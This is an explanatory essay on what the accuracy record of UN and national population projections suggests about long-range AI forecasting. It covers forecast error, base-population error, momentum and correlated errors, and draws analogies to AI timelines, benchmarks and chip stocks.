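# What the accuracy record of population projections teaches about long-range AI forecasting

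## What population projections and AI forecasts predict

A population projection is a calculation of how many people will live somewhere at a future date, given stated assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Most users read it as a forecast, a statement of what its author expects. The United Nations has published projections for the world since 1951, and national statistical offices publish their own. An AI forecast is a statement about when artificial intelligence will reach some ability, or how it will affect output, jobs and growth. The two subjects have little in common except that their forecasters often look 20 years or more ahead. Population projections are worth an AI forecaster's attention because they have a record that hardly any other field can match. Demographers have repeatedly published dated, numerical forecasts of the same quantities for decades, and enough of the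 target dates have passed for anyone to check them.

### How little anyone has checked elsewhere

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He found a few systematic studies, commissioned another, and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

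Much of the trouble in checking old forecasts comes from their wording. In 1964 forecasters wrote that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser wondered whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. Nobody can mark that forecast right or wrong. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is specific enough to check. But precise wording does not always make a forecast easy to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which had figures only for people aged 15 and over.

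Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Getting half of one's predictions right is a poor result for someone who was 90% sure of each but a good one for someone who was 50% sure. Most exercises also lacked a baseline, such as a straight continuation of the past trend, for telling hard forecasts from easy ones. Sponsors rarely planned to check the forecasts later, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Very few studies could show why one forecaster did better than another. Finally, Muehlhauser questioned whether old forecasting exercises resembled the funder's own forecasts closely enough to teach it anything. The same doubt applies to any lesson about AI drawn from demography.

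The best later evidence comes from forecasts with explicit probabilities that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely particular countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the chance of border changes and secessions. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

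The main measure of accuracy was the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists averaged 0.034 on nuclear weapons, while the other forecasters averaged 0.057. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092). Accuracy fell at longer time horizons on both subjects, and it fell two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

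Some long-range skill exists, but the evidence for it is slight. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage rests on three countries, and 65% of all answers were exactly zero. Tetlock and colleagues had picked subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Population also changes slowly but AI does not, and this difference matters for almost every comparison between the two.

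### Moving a population forward

Nearly all demographers use the cohort-component method to project populations. It ages each group of people forward one step at a time, removes the deaths, adds the births and adjusts for migration.

An imaginary country has 2,300 people: 1,000 under 25, 800 aged 25 to 49, and 500 aged 50 to 74. This starting count is the base population. A demographer projects it forward in steps of 25 years, assuming that 95% of the youngest group and 90% of the middle group survive into the next group, and that nobody lives past 75. The demographer also assumes that people in the middle group have an average of 0.9 children each during a step, all of whom survive to the end of it, and that 50 migrants aged 25 to 49 arrive at the end of every step.

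In the first step, 950 of the 1,000 young people survive into the middle group, and 50 migrants bring that group to 1,000. The 800 people who were in the middle group have 720 children, and 720 of those 800 adults survive into the oldest group. The 500 people who were in the oldest group die. The second step repeats the calculation with the new numbers. Of the 720 young people, 684 survive into the middle group, and 50 migrants join them. The 1,000 people who were in the middle group have 900 children, and 900 of those 1,000 adults survive into the oldest group.

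| Age group | Start | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 1,000 | 720 | 900 |
| 25–49 | 800 | 1,000 | 734 |
| 50–74 | 500 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 2,300 | 2,440 | 2,534 |

If half of the middle group are women, 0.9 children per person is 1.8 per woman. This is the toy country's total fertility rate (TFR), the average number of children women would have if they lived through their childbearing years and the birth rate at each age stayed at that year's level. It is below replacement level, the TFR at which a generation replaces itself without migration. Where mortality is low, replacement level is about 2.1 rather than 2, because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* (2024) gives a world TFR of 2.3, with more than half of all countries below 2.1. The toy population still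 grows for 50 years, and would do so even without the migrants, because it began with many young people and few old ones. Demographers call this population momentum.

Now suppose people actually have 0.8 children each. The country then has 2,360 people after 25 years and 2,358 after 50, so the projection is 3.4% too high at 25 years and 7.5% too high at 50. The arithmetic was correct, so the error came only from the assumed number of children. It grew with forecast length, the number of years between making a forecast and the date it refers to.

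Real projections work the same way with finer divisions. In the methodology report for the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the demographers describe a calculation for 237 countries and areas in single years of age and one-year steps. It rests on what they call the demographic balancing equation:

P(t+n) = P(t) + B − D + NM

Here P(t) is the population at the start of a step of n years, P(t+n) is the population at its end, and B, D and NM are the births, deaths and net migration in between. The equation is true by definition, but the UN Population Division points out that the method is not a complete projection method on its own, because forecasters must first project fertility, mortality and migration. A bad forecast therefore comes from an error in the base population or in one of those three assumptions.

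The base population should be questioned more than it usually is. UN analysts run the same calculation from 1950 onwards and compare the result with censuses that they have corrected for people missed or counted twice. Where the two disagree, they adjust births, deaths or migration, and sometimes the starting population, until the figures fit. In each new edition, they may revise their estimates for past years as well as their projections.

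### Who makes the projections

Each dated edition of a regularly revised forecast is called a vintage. The UN's 2024 revision is the twenty-eighth, and the UN Population Division still listed it as its flagship report in October 2026. These vintages make the UN series very useful for checking accuracy, because they include several forecasts of the same number, such as the population in 2000, made different numbers of years ahead.

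Several organizations besides the UN make population projections. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, a partner in the Wittgenstein Centre for demography, divides people by education as well as by age and sex. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a study in which the demographer Samir KC extended four of the institute's scenarios to 2300. The highest has 1.6 times as many people as the lowest in 2100 and 16 times as many in 2300. The scenarios are not forecasts, but they give an idea of how much modest differences in fertility can change the totals. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle makes global projections with a different fertility model. National statistical offices, such as the US Census Bureau, project their own countries' populations, usually with better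 data than any global producer has.

### Measuring the error

Percentage error is the forecast minus the actual value, divided by the actual value. In 1968 the UN projected a world population of 4.46 billion for 1980. The later estimate was 4.44 billion, according to Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023), so the error was about +0.5%. An error that small is close to the limit of what anyone can measure. Our World in Data also compares the UN and US Census Bureau estimates of the world's population in 2023, which differ by about 0.8%.

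Analysts judge a set of forecasts by averaging the errors in two ways. Suppose four forecasts miss by +4%, −1%, +3% and −2%. Their bias, the average with the signs kept, is +1%, so the forecasts were slightly too high on average. Their mean absolute percentage error, the average with the signs dropped, is 2.5%. Both figures are needed because errors in opposite directions cancel in the bias. Errors also cancel in world totals, where an overestimate for Asia can offset an underestimate for Europe.

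### Two kinds of AI forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast, often a probability distribution, of the date at which AI reaches a defined capability. An AI impact forecast predicts AI's effect on output, productivity, employment or some other social quantity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three moments: when a system with some capability first exists, when companies build it into widely used products, and when it begins to affect productivity, labour markets or security on a large scale. Timelines mostly concern the first moment, and economists' forecasts mostly concern the last.

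The gap between a technology's arrival and its economic effects can be long. American manufacturing didn't show sector-wide productivity gains until two to four decades after it first adopted electricity, although software spreads much faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

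One of the three main ways forecasters make AI timelines is to extend a trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the task time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. Time horizons at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and forecasters can extend that trend to estimate when models will complete tasks of any given length. Demographers do much the same when they extend a past birth rate.

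Other forecasters model inputs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing would match the human brain and when developers would have it, and arrived at a median of about 2050. Of the AI forecasting methods, this is the closest to the cohort-component method, because it states its assumptions and calculates the rest. But births, deaths and migration account for population change by definition, while the step from brain-equivalent computing to AGI is, as Sarma and colleagues note, an undemonstrated assumption. Modest changes in the brain estimate can also move the date by decades.

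Some AI forecasts come from asking people. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When researchers in the 2023 survey were asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under a definition easier to satisfy than many others. These successive answers are like the vintages, or successive editions, of a population projection. The changes between them are revisions rather than errors, because no one can say which answer was closer until the event happens.

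Impact forecasters also survey experts, or they attach a model of AI progress to a model of the economy, as the research group Epoch AI did with its GATE model. Their forecasts are hard to check because AI's effect on output per worker is the difference between actual output per worker and what it would have been without AI. A statistical office can measure the actual figure in 2035, but it cannot observe the other.

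### A quantity at a date and a date for a threshold

A projection of the population in 2050 can be checked in 2050 whatever happens, by subtracting the actual figure from the projected one, and a near miss counts as nearly right. A forecast of when AI will cross some threshold can be checked only once AI crosses it. A median of 2047 cannot be shown wrong in 2026, and a percentage error makes no sense for a calendar year. Each result also teaches much less, because all forecasts of the same AI threshold are tested by one event, while the UN's projections can be compared with outcomes in 237 countries and areas at every date.

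The usual remedy is to split the timeline into questions such as "will this happen by that date?" and grade the forecasts with the Brier score, as Tetlock and colleagues did for questions about nuclear weapons. For example, one forecaster might give a capability a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and another 60%. If it has not arrived by then, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.36. If it has, the first scores 0.81 and the second 0.16.

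In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. If AI does solve one by then, the two groups will have Brier scores of about 0.04 and 0.49. If it doesn't, their scores will be about 0.66 and 0.09. But a question like this can resolve as "yes" on any day and as "no" only at the deadline. If long-range AI forecasts are scored early, the resolved questions will therefore be mostly those where AI succeeded quickly, and the people who expected that will look better than they may in the end.

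How far a percentage error shifts a forecast date also depends on how fast the quantity grows, so an error that would be serious in a population projection may be trivial for an AI timeline. If a population grows 1% a year, a projection that is 5% too low reaches any given total about five years late. For a measure that doubles every seven months, the same error causes a delay of about two weeks.

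Demographers meet the opposite case when they forecast the year world population will peak, because the total hardly changes from year to year near a peak. In 2019 the UN projected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and no peak before then. In 2022 it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. In 2024 it kept the peak in the mid-2080s but lowered it to 10.3 billion, with 10.2 billion in 2100, according to a UN release published by Scoop as *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The figure for 2100 was 6% below the UN's projection a decade earlier. Since 2019, a revision of a few per cent in the total has brought the projected peak forward by 15 years or more.

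## How large the errors in population forecasts have been

*Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a US National Research Council report, is one of the fullest checks on population forecasts. It compared old forecasts by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau with the UN's 1998 estimates of what had happened. Forecasts of the world total were good, but those for individual countries were much less accurate. Later studies extend the record to about 2020.

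### The world total

In 1958 the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. The panel took 6.06 billion as the outcome, so the forecast was 3.6% too high after four decades. UN forecasts from 1958 onward missed the 2000 population by 2.8% on average. The errors ranged from 1% for the 1996 forecast to 7% for the 1968 one, the only one to miss by more than 4%. All the forecasts were too high, largely because fertility in several countries fell faster in the 1990s than forecasters had expected.

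The 2.8% average mixes forecasts made four years ahead with forecasts made 40 years ahead. The outcome used, 6.06 billion, was also partly a forecast, because the UN published it in 1998. The UN later raised it to 6.09 billion, which cuts the error of the 1958 forecast to 3.1%.

An earlier starting date would make the record look worse. In 1944 Frank Notestein, who later became the first director of the UN Population Division, advised planners to assume at least 3 billion people by 2000. Buettner (2020), in *World Population Prospects*, points out that this was half the eventual number. The UN's first forecasts were also too low. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, found that the first two started from population estimates that were too low and then assumed too little growth. Our World in Data notes that projections from the 1950s were often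 off by more than 10%.

For more recent dates the errors are still small, but they are no longer all in the same direction. *Global Population Projections* (Wilmoth, 2019) compared the UN's revisions from 1980 to 2017 with the world population in 2015. The highest was 3.8% too high (280 million people) and the lowest 3.1% too low (225 million). Our World in Data checked UN projections made since 1968 against estimates up to 2020 and found that most were within 1% to 2% and none missed by more than 5%. It found a smaller error in the 1968 forecast than the panel did, partly because the UN has since raised its estimate for 2000.

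### Individual countries

For countries, the panel scored nine forecasts made between 1972 and 1994: four from the UN, four from the World Bank and one from the Census Bureau. It compared them with the UN's estimates for up to 219 countries and territories, at five-year intervals up to 2000. It also tested a simple rule that continued each country's growth rate from the previous five years. The table gives the National Research Council's averages.

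| Forecast length (years) | Bias | Mean absolute percentage error | The same, with the base population corrected | Error of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3% | 3.3% | – | – |
| 5 | +0.8% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 10 | +1.5% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 15 | +2.4% | 9.4% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| 20 | +3.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 25 | +3.5% | 14.2% | 12.6% | 18.9% |
| 30 | +5.8% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% |

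The average error grew by about 2.5 percentage points for every five years of forecast length. Bias was much smaller at every length. The panel compared forecasts of equal length and found that length explained most of the difference in error, although the longest forecasts were also the oldest, so poorer methods might have contributed.

The last two columns give the fairest comparison between the demographers and the simple rule, because both start from the correct population. At five years the demographers did hardly any better, but at 20 years and beyond their errors were about 30% smaller. The simple rule also had an unfair advantage, because the panel based it on the 1998 estimates of past growth, which nobody had when the real forecasts were made. Muehlhauser complained that most long-range forecasting exercises had no such baseline. The comparison with one here suggests that detailed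 assumptions about births, deaths and migration improve forecasts mainly over long periods.

A few very bad forecasts raise the averages. The median error was about 2% at five years and rose by 2 points with every further five years, to about 12% at 30 years. Ten-year forecasts were within 10% of the later estimate for eight countries in ten. Thirty-year forecasts were more than 30% too high for one country in ten and more than 20% too low for another one in ten.

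Small countries had the worst forecasts. At 20 years, the average error was 19% for countries with fewer than a million people and 4% for those with 100 million or more. Forecasters take more care over large countries, and migration that would barely change India's population can transform a small Gulf state's. Errors were smaller in industrial regions than in developing ones at every forecast length. They were largest in the Middle East and North Africa, where 25-year forecasts were off by almost 25% on average. Errors were also much larger for countries that went through war, invasion or social collapse. In about two dozen countries, the annual growth rate changed suddenly by at least 2.5 percentage points from one five-year period to the next, and errors for those countries were two to three times as large as for others.

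Data For India's *Population projections and their track record* reports that UN forecasts made five or six years ahead came within about 1% of India's last three census counts, the latest in 2011. Forecasts for India's states were less accurate. In 2006, India's official forecasters underestimated the 2011 population of Tamil Nadu by 6.5% and that of Bihar by 6.1%.

In *Assessing the Accuracy of National Population Projections*, Thomas, Syse and colleagues (2022) checked 12 sets of official Norwegian projections made between 1996 and 2018, the oldest of them over 24 years. The projections from 2008 to 2010 never missed the total population by more than 1.25%. Those made up to 2005 fell well short in the long run, because Statistics Norway had not foreseen how many workers would arrive after the European Union expanded in 2004.

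### Too many children and too few old people

The error in a total can be smaller than the errors at particular ages. In the UN's 15-year forecasts for Europe and Northern America, the number of children under 5 was 12% too high on average, and the number of people aged 80 and over was 12% too low. For people of roughly working age, errors in the major world regions were no more than 2% in either direction. Most of those people were already alive when the forecasters began, and few of them died before the target date.

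Forecasts commonly have too many young children and too few old people, but not everywhere. The National Research Council found the reverse in China, and too few of both in India and the United States. National statistical offices in industrialised countries have made errors at least as large as the UN's. According to Keilman, it was not uncommon for their 15-year forecasts to be as much as 30% too high for children under 5 and at least 15% too low for women over 85. He concluded that those forecasts were useful for perhaps 10 to 15 years and certainly no longer. That limit matters more to someone planning schools or nursing homes than the small error in the world total.

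Norway's projections from 1999 to 2005 had too few births, while more recent ones have had too many. The projections have more consistently underestimated the number of old people, especially those between the ages of 75 and 90.

### Births, deaths and migration

The panel also checked the assumptions behind the country forecasts. Forecasts of the total fertility rate were off by an average of 0.4 children per woman 5 years ahead and 0.8 children 20 years ahead. Life expectancy forecasts were off by an average of 2.3 years at 5 years ahead and about 4 years at 20. Fertility forecasts were usually too high. Life expectancy forecasts were too low in most regions but too high in sub-Saharan Africa, partly because of AIDS.

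Forecasts for Europe did better on fertility, though by less than the quality of European data might suggest. In a 2001 follow-up study of UN projections published up to 1998, Keilman found that the projected TFR for Europe as a whole was off by 0.2 after 5 years and 0.5 after 15. Keilman and Pham later studied forecasts for 14 European countries and found average TFR errors of 0.3 at 15 years ahead and 0.4 at 25. Where women have about 1.5 children each, an error of 0.3 is a fifth of births. The forecasts for those countries also put life expectancy 1.0 to 1.3 years too low at 10 years ahead and more than 3 years too low at 20.

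Newer forecasts were not always more accurate. According to the estimates Keilman used, world life expectancy in 1985–90 was 63.0 years. The UN forecast that started from 1965 projected 62.5 years, which was closer than any of the seven later forecasts he compared. One that started from 1985 projected 61.5 years. Two years later, the UN revised that figure to 63.9, going from 1.5 years too low to 0.9 years too high for a period that had already begun.

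Net migration was the hardest of the three to forecast. In 38% of the panel's comparisons, forecasters predicted net immigration when there was net emigration, or the reverse. Even when they got the direction right, two-thirds of their figures were off by a factor of two or more. But migration errors did not grow with forecast length as the others did. A sudden inflow of refugees is about as hard to foresee two years ahead as 20.

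The National Research Council used regression to estimate how much of the variation in countries' population errors could be explained by errors in fertility, mortality or migration alone. Fertility explained 4% at 5 years and 27% at 30. Mortality never explained more than 6%. Migration explained between 25% and 32% in forecasts of 10 to 30 years, about as much as fertility at 30 years. In Norway, migration has mattered more. Thomas and colleagues found that over periods of up to ten years, migration errors sometimes moved the projected total by four percentage points or more. Errors in births mostly moved it by less than one point, and errors in deaths by less than half a point.

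### Errors in the starting population

The first row of the table above shows an average error of 3.3% before any forecasting has begun. This base error arises because forecasters have to work from old censuses and incomplete records. Between 1951 and 1996, the UN's *Demographic Yearbook* changed its figure for the 1950 world population 17 times, 13 times upward and 4 times downward. Buettner finds that the first estimate, 2.406 billion, was 5.1% lower than the 2019 figure of 2.536 billion. The 1951 estimate for 1950 was therefore less accurate than most later UN forecasts for 2000. Much of the correction came from China, where the 1953 census led the UN to add 100 million people.

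Errors for single countries can be far larger. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people when demographers had expected 123 million. Bhutan reported about a million inhabitants when it joined the UN in the early 1970s, and for decades the UN projected its population forward from that number. After a census in 2005, the UN cut its estimate for 1970 to 297,000, which means the earlier projections would have been far too high even with accurate assumptions about births and deaths.

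Bulatao, in *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, sets out a formula that shows how base error behaves over time:

P\*(t)/P(t) = [P\*(0)/P(0)] × e^((b\*−b)t) × e^((d−d\*)t) × e^((m\*−m)t)

Suppose a forecast starts with a population that is 3% too high and assumes a birth rate that is too high by 2 per 1,000 people a year. The error in the birth rate adds 1% to the forecast after 5 years and about 6% after 30 years. The error in the starting population adds 3% at both points.

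Base error therefore persists, but its share of the total error shrinks as other errors grow. The National Research Council found that base error explained at least 60% of the bias in 5-year forecasts, about 40% at 10 years, 20% at 20 years and 10% at 30. A correct starting population would have halved the average error at 5 years but reduced it by only about a tenth at 30. For individual countries, correcting the base made the forecast worse about a third of the time, because the base error had been offsetting an opposite error in the assumptions.

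These shares count only errors in the size of the starting population. Forecasters can also be wrong about current fertility, mortality and migration, so that their assumptions start from the wrong level. Bulatao found that these errors and those in the starting population together made up more than half of all error in forecasts of up to 25 years. The method counts errors that cancel out in the final total, so the result describes the quality of the inputs better than the size of the final error.

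If a census misses some people aged 35 to 39, the forecast will have too few people aged 45 to 49 ten years later. Keilman followed each age group and subtracted its error in the starting data from its error in the later forecast. For Asia, this removed more than half of the error at ages over 40, which had previously looked like a failure to foresee falling death rates.

Better data have reduced base error, and in some countries have almost removed it. Statistics Norway takes its starting population directly from a national register, so Thomas and colleagues could treat it as correct. India's starting data, by contrast, have become more outdated. Data For India noted in November 2024 that the country had still not held the census due in 2021, so forecasters were relying on a count from 2011. Some evidence also suggests that the UN's recent projections have started from world totals that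 were too low. The Overpopulation Project's *World population is growing faster than we thought* compared the revisions from 2010 to 2022 and found that every one except 2019's put growth since the previous revision higher than the UN had expected. The Overpopulation Project is an advocacy group, but the comparison uses the UN's own numbers.

### Base error in AI forecasts

AI forecasters also start from an estimate of how capable AI is now. They mostly have to rely on tests of public models, which may not be the best that exist. Axios reported in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they had released. When that is so, a forecaster who assumes the best public model is the best there is starts from too low an estimate, much as the UN did with China's population before 1953.

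The tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI systems fix software problems. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A forecaster who knows the benchmark is faulty may therefore not know whether to adjust its scores up or down.

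METR's task time horizon can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the best public model can complete tasks that take a person 8 hours, an unreleased model can complete 16-hour tasks, and both figures double every seven months. A forecaster who knows only about the public model will expect 32-hour tasks in 14 months, but the unreleased line of models will reach them in 7. For 1,024-hour tasks, the forecaster will expect to wait 49 months, and the actual wait will be 42. The forecast is seven months late in both cases, which doubles the wait for 32-hour tasks but adds only a sixth to the wait for 1,024-hour tasks.

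Base error therefore matters most for short AI timelines, especially those that extend a trend in public test results by a year or two. It matters much less for a forecast like Cotra's, with a median of about 2050, because an error of a few months is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing is needed. Unreleased models are also a smaller source of error in forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, since most firms can use only what laboratories release. Base error in those forecasts is more likely to come from poor data on how many firms use AI and what they use it for.

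Long timelines are reliable only if the gap between public and unreleased models stays about the same. Suppose the unreleased models pulled ahead by one extra doubling over two years. Their time horizon would have doubled about every five and a half months, compared with seven for public models. A forecaster using the public record would then have both the current level and the current rate of change wrong, as in Bulatao's starting-level error, and the forecast would get worse with every year it looked ahead.

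## Why population totals are easier to forecast than births

Demographers' population totals have often been nearly right even when their birth forecasts were badly wrong. Their world totals have been close because most of the people who will be alive in 30 years are already alive, and because errors for individual countries partly offset one another.

### Most of the future population is already alive

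Imagine a country of 100 million people, with no migration, where demographers expect 1.5 million births and 1 million deaths a year. They are right about the deaths, but only 1.05 million babies are born each year. For simplicity, suppose everyone who dies was alive at the start of the forecast.

| After 20 years | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under 20 | 30 million | 21 million | +43% |
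| People aged 20 and over | 80 million | 80 million | 0% |
| Total population | 110 million | 101 million | +9% |
| Growth since the start | 10 million | 1 million | +900% |

The forecast of births is 43% too high every year, but the total is only 9% too high after two decades, because the whole error is among people under 20 and there are far more people over 20. Anyone who built schools based on the forecast would still have built them for 9 million people who were never born. The last row shows that a small error in the total can hide a huge error in growth, because the total also includes the starting population of 100 million.

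The UN's least accurate forecast for 2000, made in 1968 and published in 1973, had the same fault on a smaller scale. It put the world population at 6.49 billion, between 6% and 7% above the later estimate of 6.09 billion. But the 1965 population was already about half the forecast total. The UN expected the world to gain 3.20 billion people between 1965 and 2000, and it gained about 2.7 billion, or 16% less. Fertility was the main reason. The UN had expected the average number of children per woman to fall from 4.7 to 3.3 over roughly that period. By later estimates it fell from 4.9 to 2.8, a drop 50% larger than forecast.

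A good part of a population total is known even 50 years in advance, because many of the people it will count are already alive. The National Research Council noted that, under the World Bank's 1998 projections, about half the people then alive would still be alive in 2050 and would make up a third of that year's population.

The present age structure also affects future births, since it largely determines the number of potential mothers. The UN Population Division expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. It attributes 79% of the growth it projects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to today's youthful age structure. This is the same population momentum as in the first section's toy country. *Momentum of Population Growth*, an encyclopedia entry, cites UN calculations that Nigeria would still have grown from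 114 million people to 183 million by 2050 if Nigerian women had switched to replacement-level fertility in 2000.

Momentum can also shrink a population, because a country with few young people will later have few parents. According to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*, 64 countries and territories had passed their peak by 2026. An Our World in Data author tested South Korea with the site's population tool and found no plausible rise in births, life expectancy or immigration that would stop its decline.

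This protection against error lasts about one generation. The National Research Council found very little compounding of uncertainty in forecasts of up to 25 years, because most of the women who will have children in that time are already alive when the forecast begins. After that, forecasters have to predict both the number of mothers and how many children each will have. In the imaginary country, if women kept having 30% fewer children than expected, the small generation would have an even smaller one, and the forecast of births would go from 43% too high to about twice the actual number.

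Population momentum is almost no help in forecasting beyond 2100. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term population projections*, calculated what would happen if world fertility stayed low and later rose back to replacement level. The population would settle at about 8 billion if the rise began in 2125, but at between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility had fallen first, if it began in 2175.

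Large-scale migration can overwhelm momentum much sooner. Our World in Data calculates that with no migration the US population would shrink by 60 million by 2100, leaving it 130 million smaller than the UN projects. Migration hardly affects the world total. Spears and colleagues report that leaving it out changes the UN's projection for 2100 by 12 million people, or about 0.12%.

### When country errors cancel

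The National Research Council found that the average error for a country has been about eight times the error for the world. Part of that gap arises because an average over countries gives Malta the same weight as China, and forecasts for large countries are better. Countries with 100 million people or more hold about 60% of the world's population, so their smaller errors largely determine the world error. Country errors also partly cancel in the world total. Errors in migration cancel completely, as long as forecasters make the world's emigrants equal its immigrants, but errors in births and deaths cancel only to the extent that they are unrelated across countries.

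Correlation measures how closely they are related. It is 0 if one country's error is no guide to another's, and 1 if the errors always move together. Suppose the world consisted of 100 countries of equal size, each with a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10%, and the correlation between any two was ρ. The typical error in the world total would be:

10% × √(1/100 + 99/100 × ρ)

With no correlation, the error in the total would be 1%. A correlation of 0.11 would raise it to 3.4%, and one of 0.46 to 6.8%. Increasing the number of countries to 1,000 would lower the error only slightly, to 3.3% at a correlation of 0.11.

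Those two correlations come from *Regional probabilistic fertility forecasting by modeling between-country correlations* (Fosdick and Raftery, 2014), which used UN estimates for 1950 to 2010 to compare each country's fertility rate in every five-year period with a statistical model's prediction from the period before. When both countries in a pair had fewer than five children per woman, the correlation between the model's errors for them was 0.11 if they had no geographical or colonial tie and 0.46 if they were neighbours in the same region. When at least one country had higher fertility than that, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.13.

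Fosdick and Raftery then checked how much the correlation between countries' errors mattered for 22 world regions between 1990 and 2010. They calculated ranges that should have contained the actual fertility rate 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 68% of the time when they treated countries' errors as independent, and 75% when they allowed for correlation. The improvement may be slightly overstated, because they had estimated the correlations from data that included the test years. Correlation made the biggest difference in regions with many countries of moderate size. It tripled the variance (the square of the standard deviation) for Eastern Africa but barely changed it for Eastern Asia, where China has most of the people and other countries' errors can do little to offset its own.

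Errors are more alike among low-fertility countries, so the falling birth rates of recent decades may have caused errors to cancel out less. But the evidence is mixed. The National Research Council compared errors in total population across seven large regions and found a median correlation of 0.29 in UN forecasts from 1950 to 1965, but only 0.08 in those from 1970 onwards. It suggested that better data might explain the drop.

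When forecast errors for different countries share a cause, they cancel less in the world total. A simple rule that continues each country's current growth rate had errors only about a third larger than the demographers' for countries, but about nine times larger for the world. This is probably because the rule ignores the fall in fertility in most of the world, so its forecasts are too high nearly everywhere. Demographers did expect fertility to fall, which partly explains why their world totals were good.

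The UN's forecasts of the population in 2000, made from 1958 onwards, were all too high, mainly because they underestimated the fall in fertility. These errors are not independent, though, because all the forecasts were for the same year and so were affected by the same unexpectedly large fall.

Something similar may be happening now. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They found fertility still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stability in any. They project that the world population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, while the UN expects about 10 billion by then and a later peak of 10.3 billion. If the economists are right, the UN's 30-year forecast will be about 10% too high, a far larger error than its world forecasts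 usually have. Their forecast is bold, because momentum alone would take the population to about 9.6 billion by 2054 if fertility were at replacement level. A peak of 9 billion therefore requires fertility to fall well below replacement soon, unless the UN's starting figures are too high.

### Computing power as AI's slow-moving stock

The closest thing AI has to a population is the world's stock of AI chips. Forecasters measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026 and adds that the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. In October 2026,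 it reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

At least one forecast of this stock can already be checked. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The 2025 figure was at most about 20% too high compared with Epoch AI's count. The power demand forecast of 15 gigawatts may have been up to 50% too high.

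The chip forecast was close partly by luck. Dean thought there were 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the number to roughly double in a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that the stock started at about 5 million and tripled. If both used comparable definitions, Dean overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth, and the two errors offset each other.

The forecast for the end of 2026 also looks about right. If the world added 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 2.5 times as many in 2026, the total would be 40 million, as Dean predicted. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and a forecast made less than two years ahead is an easy test by demographers' standards.

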